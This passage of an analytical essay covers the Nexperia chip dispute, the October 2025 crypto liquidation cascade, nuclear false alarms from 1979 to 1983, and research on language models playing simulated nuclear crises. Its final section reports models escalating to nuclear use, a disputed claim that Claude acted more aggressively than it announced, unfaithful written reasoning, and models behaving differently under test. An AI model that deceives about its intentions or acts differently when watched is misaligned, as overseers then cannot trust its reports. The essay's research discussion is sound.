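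Karremans told as few people as possible, because Zhang might have moved faster if he had heard about the intervention. This secrecy made things worse, because officials could not ask carmakers how long their stocks of chips would last. In Brunnermeier's terms, different people held parts of the collective understanding, but they could not talk to one another without defeating the intervention.

### Who got the chips moving again

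On 1 November the Chinese commerce ministry announced that it would exempt some exports. The same day a White House factsheet showed that the American and Chinese governments had discussed Nexperia in their own trade talks. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order. By early December, he said, China had not lifted its restrictions, but many companies were receiving licences. Solving the problem that the Dutch government's own measure had caused depended heavily on a deal between the American and Chinese governments.

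Karremans told *The Guardian* that he would do the same again, but later admitted that he "could certainly have handled things differently", according to Dutch News' *Dutch MPs show more understanding for Nexperia intervention* (2025). On 4 December he told parliament it was an open question whether his order had caused the geopolitical consequences. Two weeks later he wrote that the order had led to the Chinese export restrictions. He also promised an evaluation once the case had calmed down.

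The dispute over Nexperia was still unresolved in November 2026. The Enterprise Chamber had ordered an investigation in February and left its temporary measures in place, so Wingtech still owned Nexperia but did not control it. Wingtech sued in China for 8 billion yuan, and in August a Chinese court froze Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries for three years. Nexperia in turn sought $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). On 11 November the Dutch court ordered further protection against interference by Wingtech (Reuters, 2026, *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight*). Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*).

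The dispute has also made the company harder to understand. Before the order, its two halves exchanged instructions and accounts. Now Nexperia says it gets no useful answer when it asks for financial information about its Chinese subsidiaries (Evertiq, *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response*, 2026). Wingtech's auditor could not verify 57% of Wingtech's assets, most of them in parts of Nexperia that Wingtech cannot reach (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*, 2026).

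### Did the order work?

Karremans wanted to keep Europe and China dependent on each other, with European factories making wafers and Chinese ones packaging them. Each side would then have a reason to keep supplying the other. If wafer production also moved to China, Europe would have nothing to withhold.

The Chinese half has since tried to do without European wafers. In August 2026 its chief executive said it had reached mass production on larger, 12-inch wafers less than eleven months after losing the European ones (Zhang, *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, 2026). That is a company's claim in a state newspaper, but *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (Yicai Global, 2026) also describes a gradual recovery. The European half's interim chief executive said it had gained customers who want chips that don't pass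 through China, and he thought the two halves might still reunite (TechNode, *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations*, 2026). A few days later the court-appointed officials were preparing to ask investors about buying a stake (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

*When the chips are down*, published by the European foreign policy think tank ECFR, warned early on that the order risked producing the result it was meant to prevent. Karremans answered that China would have become independent of European wafers even sooner if he had done nothing, because Zhang would have moved the technology there. This is a strong argument if the reports about Zhang were right, and the European factories are still running. But the whole strategy depended on how long China would need to replace the wafers, and when a member of parliament asked about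 this, Karremans first said he had no view and then declined to discuss it in public.

Farrell and Newman's theory explains the Chinese response better than the Dutch order. The Dutch government had authority over the headquarters, which legally controlled the rest of the company, but the order worked only as long as managers in China obeyed. China's government had authority over the buildings where 70% of the chips were packaged. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) concluded that China seemed ready to use such chokepoints more often. But chokepoints can lose their value quickly, as both halves of Nexperia began looking for ways to operate without each other as soon as the governments used them.

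### The tariff threat of 10 October 2025

On 9 October 2025 China's government announced tighter controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The next day President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. He gave the details shortly before 5 p.m. New York time, after the stock market had closed for the weekend.

On crypto exchanges, which never close, bitcoin fell from above $120,000 earlier that day to about $105,000, and some smaller coins briefly lost more than half their value. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of positions that exchanges closed by force within a day, far more than ever before. The true total was probably higher, because some exchanges don't publish every forced closure.

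Many of these positions were perpetual futures, contracts that never expire. Regular payments between buyers and sellers keep a contract's price close to that of a coin. Each contract has one trader who gains if the price rises and another who gains if it falls. Traders can borrow heavily, and a computer closes their positions when their money runs low.

Suppose a trader deposits $1,000 and buys a contract on a tenth of a bitcoin when bitcoin costs $100,000. Her position is worth $10,000, so her leverage is 10, and a fall of 10% will use up her deposit. (*Autodeleveraging (2025)* gives a similar example.) Leaving out fees, her account changes like this as the price falls:

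| Price of bitcoin | Her loss | What is left of her deposit |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| $95,000 | $500 | $500 |
| $90,450 | $955 | $45 |
| $90,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| $88,000 | $1,200 | –$200 |

The exchange then takes up to three steps:

1. **Liquidation.** Suppose the exchange requires her to keep at least 0.5% of the position's value. She reaches that limit at about $90,450, where the position is worth $9,045 and she has $45 left. The exchange's computer starts selling her contract immediately. A pension fund facing a margin call in 2022 had a day or two to find money, but she has no time at all.
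2. **The insurance fund.** If the computer sells above $90,000, her deposit covers the loss. In a crash the best offer may be $88,000, which leaves a hole of $200. The exchange fills it from a fund that it keeps for this purpose.
3. **Auto-deleveraging.** If the fund runs out, the exchange picks a trader who bet on a fall and closes his position at $90,000, although the market price is $88,000. If he sold a tenth of a bitcoin at $100,000, he makes $1,000 instead of $1,200. His missing $200 fills the hole.

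Most exchanges choose these traders from a queue, usually with the most profitable and most leveraged at the front. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) cites an estimate by the researcher Tarun Chitra that exchanges with such queues handle about 95% of trading in perpetual futures. Several large exchanges reached this last step on 10 October. One of them, Hyperliquid, used it to close about $2.1 billion of positions in twelve minutes.

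A trader at the front of the queue may have been hedging rather than betting on a fall. A market maker, for example, might own a tenth of a bitcoin and have sold a contract on the same amount, so that he neither gains nor loses when the price moves. If the exchange closes his contract, he still owns the bitcoin and loses money if the crash continues. He then has good reason to sell it and stop quoting prices, which leaves even fewer buyers for the next liquidation.

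Auto-deleveraging works without anyone having to diagnose the problem, and it kept the exchanges solvent, as intended. According to *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026), exchanges rely on a fixed rule because they often can't recover money from crypto traders later, so they have to make up losses on the spot. By contrast, when nickel prices soared in March 2022, people at the London Metal Exchange had the power to suspend the market and cancel a morning's trades. They did both, which infuriated the traders who had been winning.

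### Disputed causes

Hardly anyone doubts that the tariff threat started the fall, but accounts differ on what turned it into a collapse.

Binance, the largest exchange, blamed the shock to the wider market and the amount traders had borrowed, while its critics blamed the exchange itself. Traders there could use USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, as collateral. Binance valued it at the price on its own exchange, where it dropped to about 65 cents while staying close to a dollar elsewhere. As a result, traders lost their collateral and then their positions through no fault of their own. Binance paid about $283 million in compensation, but pointed out that the market had reached its low about fifteen minutes before USDe and similar tokens fell below their intended value.

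If that timing is right, the collateral problem cannot have caused the main fall, though it clearly added to losses afterwards. Some traders suspected a deliberate attack, because Binance had announced a few days earlier that it would change how it valued these tokens, and an attacker would have wanted to act before the change. Nobody has proved this. Others stressed that market makers stopped buying, partly because auto-deleveraging had closed their hedges. This explanation fits both Binance's account and its critics'.

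Hyperliquid publishes its rules and carries them out on a public record, so researchers could reconstruct what happened there in detail. Researchers studying Binance depend much more on what the company releases.

American officials knew that tariff announcements move markets. In April 2025, shares and government bonds fell after an earlier announcement, and Trump suspended many of those tariffs within a week. There is no public sign that officials considered crypto traders' leverage in October, and it is hard to argue that they should have. Most of the losses hit people who had chosen to borrow, and the banking system was barely affected. Officials would have needed to understand the crypto market if more of the economy had depended on it.

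Trump and China's president agreed on a truce three weeks later, and the tariff never took effect. People who still held their coins could wait for a recovery, but traders whose positions the computers had closed could not get them back. The Treasury could undo much of the damage from its Rusal sanctions with a new licence because companies still had their contracts and factories. A government can withdraw a threat just as easily, but that doesn't reverse what automatic systems have already done in response.

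### A map of Hungary's economy

Data can remove some of this ignorance. Hungarian companies have to tell the tax authority about their larger sales to one another. Christian Diem, Stefan Thurner and colleagues used these records for 2017 to reconstruct who bought from whom among 91,595 companies, and in 2022 they published estimates of the effects each company's failure would have.

The simulation removes one company, so its suppliers lose a customer and its customers lose an input. The effect on customers depends on the input. A carmaker that gets only 40% of the steel it needs can build at most 40% of its cars, however many tyres it has, but one that loses its usual consultants can carry on almost as before. Each company that cuts production then affects its own suppliers and customers, so the simulation repeats the calculation until the results stop changing, then adds up the lost output.

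Only 32 companies, or 0.035% of the total, were extremely risky. The failure of any one of them would have affected about 23% of the country's production, while 99.8% of companies would each have affected less than 1%. A company's risk depended heavily on its position in the network, and size did not explain the difference. Some fairly small companies were risky because they supplied something essential to a large one. The riskiest companies had similar risk scores because they were closely connected, so the failure of any one would spread to the same group of companies.

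Ordinary economic statistics can't show this, because they combine the figures for all the companies in an industry. In a later study of 243,399 Hungarian companies, the same researchers simulated a shock like the start of the pandemic and found that industry-level data underestimated the losses by up to 37%. Haldane had made a similar complaint about financial regulators, who knew about the banks but not the links between them.

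The 23% is a rough figure because the researchers had to guess each company's essential inputs from its industry, and a real company might find a new supplier or use its stocks for a while. The ranking is probably more reliable than the amounts, and an official with limited time needs the ranking most.

A map like this would have helped the US Treasury in 2018, because it could have looked up which smelters relied on Aughinish. But the map would have had to cover several countries, and Hungary's tax records don't extend past its border. Governments may also not want to pool such records, because an enemy could pick targets from a list of the companies that could bring down an economy.

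The Dutch government, by contrast, knew where the chips went. It needed to predict how China's government and Nexperia's Chinese managers would respond, and tax records do not contain that information. A map of the supply chain drawn in September 2025 would also have soon become inaccurate, because within weeks the managers on both sides were looking for new suppliers.

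## False nuclear alarms and the war scare of 1979–1983

The Dutch minister had weeks to find out how China would respond to his order, but officers who see a missile attack on a warning screen have only minutes. They may have to decide whether to believe the warning before anyone can explain it. Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet computers falsely reported several nuclear attacks. People recognised the error each time, but researchers disagree about how much this was due to safeguards and how much to luck.

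### The American warning system

A land-based missile takes about thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast takes much less. American satellites looked for the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars then tracked the missile itself. Something that fools a heat sensor will rarely fool a radar, so each was a check on the other.

The data went to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command in Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to the Pentagon, to a backup post in Maryland, and to Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers. These posts also received data directly from the satellites and some of the radars.

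Officers discussed suspicious signals in telephone conferences. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 and another 78 about possible threats to North America. More serious conferences, which brought in senior commanders, took place four times in 1979 and 1980. Nobody had ever convened the highest-level conference, which included the president.

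### Training data on live screens, 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, US warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles on their way, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The data came from attack-simulation software that technicians were testing on NORAD's live computers, and it somehow got into the regular warning display. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's flying command post, although the president was not on board.

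According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, satellite data had still not confirmed any missiles six minutes later, and leaders decided against retaliating. Notes made at the time by William Odom, an assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, cast doubt on the well-known story that Brzezinski was one minute from calling President Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. Brzezinski may have confused two alarms. After another false alarm, about a missile launched off Oregon, Odom told Brzezinski he had wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

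Officials knew within weeks that test data had caused the November alarm, but they never established how. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) show that four months later, NORAD's commander was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had made the mistake. Before the alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but officials refused for lack of money. Afterward they paid $16 million for a separate test centre, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

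### The faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines were working. The test messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980, a 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's officers could not see what their equipment was sending.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the 3 June alarm in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). At 2:25 a.m. a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles, and eighteen seconds later, 200. By the senators' account, officers there phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The officers still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft and told them to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Another screen,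 probably at the Pentagon, showed 220 missiles that had already landed.

The officers soon concluded that the data were false because, according to Hart and Goldwater, the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. Only the first of these reasons depended on the design of the warning system. If the chip had sent the same plausible number to every post, the officers' only evidence of a false alarm would have been that the sensors had detected nothing.

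Even so, the alarm lasted 33 minutes. Long after NORAD had said there was no threat, the Pentagon's duty officer convened a conference of senior commanders, which led a flying command post to take off in the Pacific. Hart and Goldwater accepted that he called the conference to make sure everyone knew the alarm was false. Podvig finds their view much too generous and sees no reasonable explanation for the conference.

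Three days later NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. The false numbers reappeared, and the bomber crews started their engines again. By 14 June investigators suspected the chip, but in July the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Carter that they could not make it fail again.

NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning, and gave its officers a display of what they were sending. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. In 1985 GAO found that false warnings had continued despite these changes.

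### Stanislav Petrov, 26 September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that a satellite had detected a missile launched from the United States, and a few minutes later it reported four more. It automatically sent the alarm to higher command posts. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had his crew check the equipment, and they found nothing wrong. But the crew could also look at the satellite's pictures, which showed no launch. Petrov reported that the alarm was false.

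The pictures were only a partial check, because they came from the same satellites. Ground radars would have provided an independent check, but they could not detect a missile until minutes later, as Physics Today notes. Petrov therefore relied heavily on what he already knew. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, lists his reasons: a surprise attack was unlikely even in a tense year, a real one would involve far more than a few missiles, and the new satellite system was unreliable.

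Petrov did not know what had caused the alarm, but he only needed to judge whether it looked like an attack. His reasoning would have helped much less if the same fault had falsely shown 500 missiles instead of five.

A commission later found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, the satellite's low viewing angle, chosen to reduce glare from the sun, had instead increased it. By the next year, the Soviet Union had apparently assigned a backup satellite to view the American missile fields from a different angle.

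Petrov is often credited with preventing a nuclear war, but Podvig thinks accounts of the danger are somewhat exaggerated. At least three levels of command stood between Petrov and a decision. The leadership would probably have done no more than issue a "preliminary command", which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The General Staff would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

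Soviet leaders could wait because they expected enough of their missiles to survive an attack. Their radars would also have given them too little warning to do much else. American planners, by contrast, had recently added an option to launch missiles before the enemy's arrived. In a 1979 memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019), Odom objected that the warning systems were "just not good enough" for this.

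### Able Archer 83

In November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm, staff at NATO headquarters rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. NATO was not planning an attack, but some Soviet officials feared that the West might use an exercise as cover for one, and Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert.

From 1981, the KGB told its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing for war, such as lights burning late in government buildings. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, said his colleagues reported such signs even when they did not believe them, because Moscow had asked for them. The evidence Soviet leaders collected therefore partly reflected their own fears.

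The Americans made the opposite mistake. They knew they were not about to attack, so they found it hard to believe that anyone thought they were. In 1984 an American intelligence estimate described heightened Soviet readiness but concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict.

A presidential advisory board reviewed the evidence in 1990 and disagreed, concluding that the Soviet fear had probably been real and that the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger" without knowing it. History News Network's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified. Reagan was really scared* reports that the National Security Archive spent twelve years getting the review released and presented it as proof that the war scare was real.

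The board praised one decision in particular, made by Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air force in Europe. He saw signs of the Soviet preparations and advised against raising American readiness in response. If he had advised raising it, Soviet commanders would have seen the signs they were looking for. The board called his decision fortunate but ill-informed, because he did not know how frightened the Soviets might be.

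Some historians, including Simon Miles and Vojtech Mastny, think the danger was much smaller. Using records from the Soviet Union's former allies, they found little sign that Soviet leaders expected an attack that week. The allies' intelligence services followed the exercise and largely recognised it as such. Commanders may have raised the readiness of some aircraft only as a precaution, as NATO commanders would have done during a large Soviet exercise.

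The evidence is much better for the precautions than for panic in Moscow, where many of the relevant records remain closed. But Miles and Mastny's argument does not justify the confidence of the American analysts of 1984, who could not have known what those records contained and relied heavily on the assumption that the Soviet Union saw American intentions as Americans did.

### Did the safeguards work?

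In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the American alarms and other nuclear near-accidents to test two theories. One was Perrow's theory of accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems. The other, high-reliability theory, came from researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They argued that organisations can run dangerous technology with very few accidents if leaders put safety first, build in backups, let people on the spot make decisions, and keep training and learning.

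Their main disagreement is about backups. Suppose two warning systems each report a false attack in one hour out of a thousand. If their faults are independent, both will do so in the same hour once in a million hours, or about once in 114 years. But if 5% of the false reports come from a component that feeds both systems, both will report a false attack in the same hour once in 20,000 hours, or about every two years and three months. The backup still helps, but far less than designers who overlooked the shared component would expect.

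NORAD's computers were a shared component of this kind, because they combined data from all the sensors. The test message also fits Perrow's argument, because engineers added it to make the communication lines more reliable, but it meant that a broken chip could produce a false warning of an attack.

Sagan had expected the evidence to favour high-reliability theory, but he concluded that Perrow's theory explained more of it. He found, for example, that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a radar station in New Jersey had reported a missile from Cuba while its operators were running a test tape. The same kind of mistake happened at NORAD in 1979 and in the Soviet Union in 1978, when a commander demonstrating his radar's computer to a visiting party official set off an alarm about a Chinese attack. Secrecy prevented the two countries from learning from each other, and NORAD had apparently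 not learned enough from its own history.

Defenders of high-reliability theory can reply that people caught every one of these errors. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked properly in June 1980. NORAD had also learned from the November error, since it did not launch fighters in June.

Sagan thought luck had helped too. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one of them seemed to be heading for the United States. If the chip had failed that day, the sensors would have shown real missiles at the same time as the false ones.

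The absence of war is weak evidence of safety. If there were ten serious alarms and each had a 26% chance of starting a war, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.74¹⁰) of getting through all ten without one. Hardly anyone thinks the risk was that high, but the absence of war alone cannot rule it out. Perrow's theory better explains why the faults kept happening, while the Berkeley researchers' work helps explain why officers were good at recognising them.

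### Human control and AI

The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear weapons as militaries adopt AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not agree on a way to verify this. Russia had not made a comparable pledge by the end of 2025. In autumn 2025, states at the United Nations backed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but most nuclear-armed states did not support it.

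American commanders have said they want AI to help sort information and prepare options while people make the decisions. Governments reveal little about their use of AI in warning systems, so outsiders cannot tell how much the officers on duty already depend on it.

A promise to keep a person in charge of the decision does not ensure that the person will know what is happening. People were in charge throughout the alarm of 3 June 1980, and Podvig concludes from it that having a human in the loop guarantees nothing. He suggests that if the screen had shown a sophisticated AI system's assessment instead of a row of numbers, a call to NORAD might not have helped, because the officers there might not have known how the system reached its assessment.

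AI might also prevent some false alarms. A better program might have recognised the sunlight that set off the Soviet alarm in 1983. But Petrov was suspicious partly because the system was unreliable, and an officer whose system has been right for twenty years will have less reason to doubt it. He will still need access to the original sensor data, as Petrov had, and training to interpret it.

He will also need time. American and Russian leaders can both still choose to retaliate before confirming an attack, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia's published doctrine has explicitly allowed this since 2020, and a 2024 revision extended it to mass launches of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects the wording is meant partly to keep opponents guessing, because Russia has the same reasons to wait that the Soviet Union had.

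## Language models in simulated international crises

Petrov doubted the Soviet computer partly because he knew it was unreliable. Officials who take advice from an AI system in a crisis will also need to know when to doubt it. Researchers have therefore begun testing language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in simulated crises. A model's behaviour in one simulation is a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

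### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

On every turn, each model wrote an assessment, forecast its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. At nuclear levels, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would make an action more extreme than the model had chosen, and only the side that had the accident knew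 about it.

Each model made 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself. This is how often it reached three levels of escalation:

| Model | Limited nuclear strike or higher | Threat to destroy cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war in two games, both times by accident. It had chosen a final warning in one and several smaller nuclear strikes in the other. Gemini chose all-out war once. No model picked any of the eight concessions on the list, not even a symbolic one, however badly it was losing.

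Payne reports that nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. The true figure may be lower, because he counts every action ranked at or above a limited strike as nuclear use, and two of those actions are threats.

The most important result for predicting these systems is that GPT-5.2 behaved differently when a game had a deadline. Nine games had no deadline and could run for up to 40 turns, while the other twelve had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against the other models without a deadline, but won six out of eight with one. Luck could partly explain such a short record, but it less easily explains the change in behaviour. GPT-5.2 reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one.

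A tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have called GPT-5.2 cautious. In Brunnermeier's terms, that description would have been right only until somebody added a deadline, and then it would have been badly wrong. Gemini made the same mistake on the last turn of two games. It predicted a milder action than the one GPT-5.2 took, because GPT-5.2 had so often threatened more than it carried out.

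Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines and the stories. The games with deadlines also had the most frightening stories, such as a planned coup or an imminent nuclear attack, so the stories may have mattered as much as the deadlines.

### What the models' written reasoning revealed

The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning during the games, and some of it could have helped a reader guess what they would do. For example, Claude wrote that threatening to destroy cities would show resolve without using strategic weapons, and it never went further than the threat.

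At other times, the models' reasoning did not match what they did next. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 accurately described how its opponents were exploiting its restraint but did not change its behavior. In one of the two games that Gemini misjudged, it wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might be hiding a real attack, but then predicted another threat rather than an attack.

Payne also interprets Claude's behavior as deliberate deception. Claude's low-level actions usually matched what it had announced, but 70% of its middle-level actions were more extreme than announced. Payne quotes a passage as Claude's admission, but in it Claude compares its action with the move it expected from its opponent, not with its own announcement. The passage therefore does not show that Claude planned the gap between its announcements and its actions.

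More generally, a model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer. Payne's defence is that each model wrote its assessment before it chose an action, and that he fed the assessment into that choice. This rules out a justification written afterwards, but it doesn't prove that the assessment caused the choice. A stronger test would be to alter the written assessment and see whether the action changed.

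Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 was cautious because it was trained with human ratings that rewarded harmless answers, but he says he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI. Because the games didn't establish the cause, testers cannot tell what else besides a deadline might make the model less cautious.

### Other games, other answers

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024) let language models run eight invented nations. All five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

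Results from newer models conflict. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), Payne called the earlier warning overly simplistic. The models he tested on three short geopolitical scenarios in English chose to escalate once in more than 700 decisions. Six months later he published the games in which most sides turned to nuclear weapons. Differences between the models may explain some of the gap, but the tasks were also very different. The scenarios called for single decisions in a diplomatic setting, while the games were long contests for territory.

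*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz et al., 2024) compared how teams of national-security experts and language models simulating such teams responded to the same imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions.

On the rest, the models' choices differed systematically from the experts'. A simulated team's aggressiveness depended on the model and on whether the researchers had it write out a discussion among the players or asked directly for the team's actions. The simulations also failed to reproduce the influence of players' backgrounds and preferences. The study's findings are more mixed than Payne's summary, which says that models were significantly more aggressive than people. Still, a planner who used a model to stand in for a rival government would not know beforehand which half of its answers to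 trust.

Comparisons between models and people are still scarce, according to *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), which tests several newer models in exercises designed for training people. It measures how often a model picks the same action as people did and, separately, how severe its choices are. The distinction matters because a model that chooses a different sanction than people did is less worrying than one that prefers an air strike.

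### Why a game may not carry over

Payne's instructions pushed the models towards force. In one scenario, Payne told them that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation and that success required decisive nuclear action. The scoring also favoured force, because a side that conceded lost ground to any opponent that did not, and civilian deaths did not affect the score. No model conceded anything, which is not very surprising under these rules.

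Payne replies that if the instructions had dictated the models' behaviour, the models would have behaved alike, and they did not. This is a good defence of his comparison between the models, since all three faced the same rules. But it doesn't mean that the rates of nuclear use predict what a model would advise in a real crisis.

Even the language of the instructions may affect a model's choices. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment that varied only that language. Each model read the same nine rounds of a worsening dispute between two invented countries and chose the tenth move on a scale from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch a nuclear weapon). The paper's subtitle, "Try Asking It in Japanese", suggests that models were less likely to recommend a nuclear strike when the instructions were in Japanese.

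The researchers used a game partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. A safety test using the direct question would have recorded a refusal without showing what the same model does when a nuclear launch is one number on a scale.

The models also had nothing at stake. Payne suggests that fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a program whose only exposure to nuclear war is through text may lack an equivalent. People in war games aren't in danger either, but they at least fear war. A model may also respond differently when it is being tested, the problem described in the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026).

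Findings about a model also go out of date. Payne expected newer versions, possibly with different behavior, to replace his three models soon. Officials who have learned a model's weaknesses may have to start again after an update, whereas those who studied a rival leader for ten years could expect some of their knowledge to last.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) is more hopeful, arguing that users can control escalation by changing a model's settings and instructions. This is probably true, given how sensitive the models are to both. But careless instructions can also make a model less restrained, and the person who reads its advice may not have written them.

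### How far people defer to machine advice

Bad advice does little harm if people reject it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether 9,000 adults in nine countries would do so. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation, described as coming from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer.

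People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of switching after AI advice. That chance rose to 25% as background in AI increased, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Switching wasn't always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. But the pattern fits the researchers' prediction that people who know a little about AI rely on it more than beginners or experts do.

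In 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). When the AI contradicted a participant's first answer and the picture was clear enough to check, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%.

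These figures understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they include many trials in which the AI was right. In trials where the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for differences between the two groups.

Both groups made the opposite mistake much more often, sticking to a wrong answer when the AI's advice was correct. This happened in about 45% of the trials in which the AI contradicted them. Training may have made the cadets better at rejecting bad advice, but it did not make them better at accepting good advice.

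Training may not explain even the first difference. The cadets were much better at the task to begin with, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. The researchers adjusted for this but could not adjust for the three years between the surveys, during which ChatGPT appeared and many people learned that AI makes mistakes.

Real accidents have involved both errors by automated systems and people rejecting correct information from them. Horowitz and Kahn note that in 2003, errors in the automatic identification system of American Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Kahn and colleagues describe the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme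 stress, rejected the identification.

The experiments probably understate how hard it is to judge a language model's advice. Participants received a one-word answer that they could compare with a picture. A minister who reads a language model's fluent argument that a rival is bluffing has no picture to check it against. The review that Kahn and colleagues cite also found that people make more of these errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

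### The case for asking a model anyway

Leaders and their advisers misjudge crises even without computers. They consider only a few options, and junior staff may hesitate to question the assumptions behind them. Payne argues that models could test a plan by playing through thousands of simulated crises, which would be far too expensive with human experts.

His own games include a useful challenge. In the scenario that demanded decisive nuclear action, Claude began one game by returning its forces to their original positions. It wrote that the intelligence about an enemy attack had significant gaps, and that acting on it could start the war Claude was trying to prevent. Three turns later, it added that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack. That suggestion could have helped American analysts in 1984, when they dismissed Soviet fears about Able Archer.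 Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2 in the same scenario, started an all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn.

Officials can use a suggestion like Claude's without knowing whether the model is generally reliable, because they can re-examine the intelligence themselves. If the suggestion is wrong, they have lost some time. But if a model predicts that a rival will back down, officials have to know how often such predictions come true, and they cannot learn this from the experiments so far.

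But even a list of options can mislead by leaving some out. None of the three models in Payne's games ever proposed a concession, and officials using a model that behaves the same way may not notice that the option is missing. They would be safer drawing up their own list first and using the model to add to it.

### What armed forces are known to use

Much of what armed forces have disclosed about language models concerns planning and office work. In March 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale AI to build Thunderforge, a system that uses language models to help military staff draft plans and test them in simulations. By July the Pentagon had agreed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a website that gave its staff access to commercial models, beginning with Google's Gemini.

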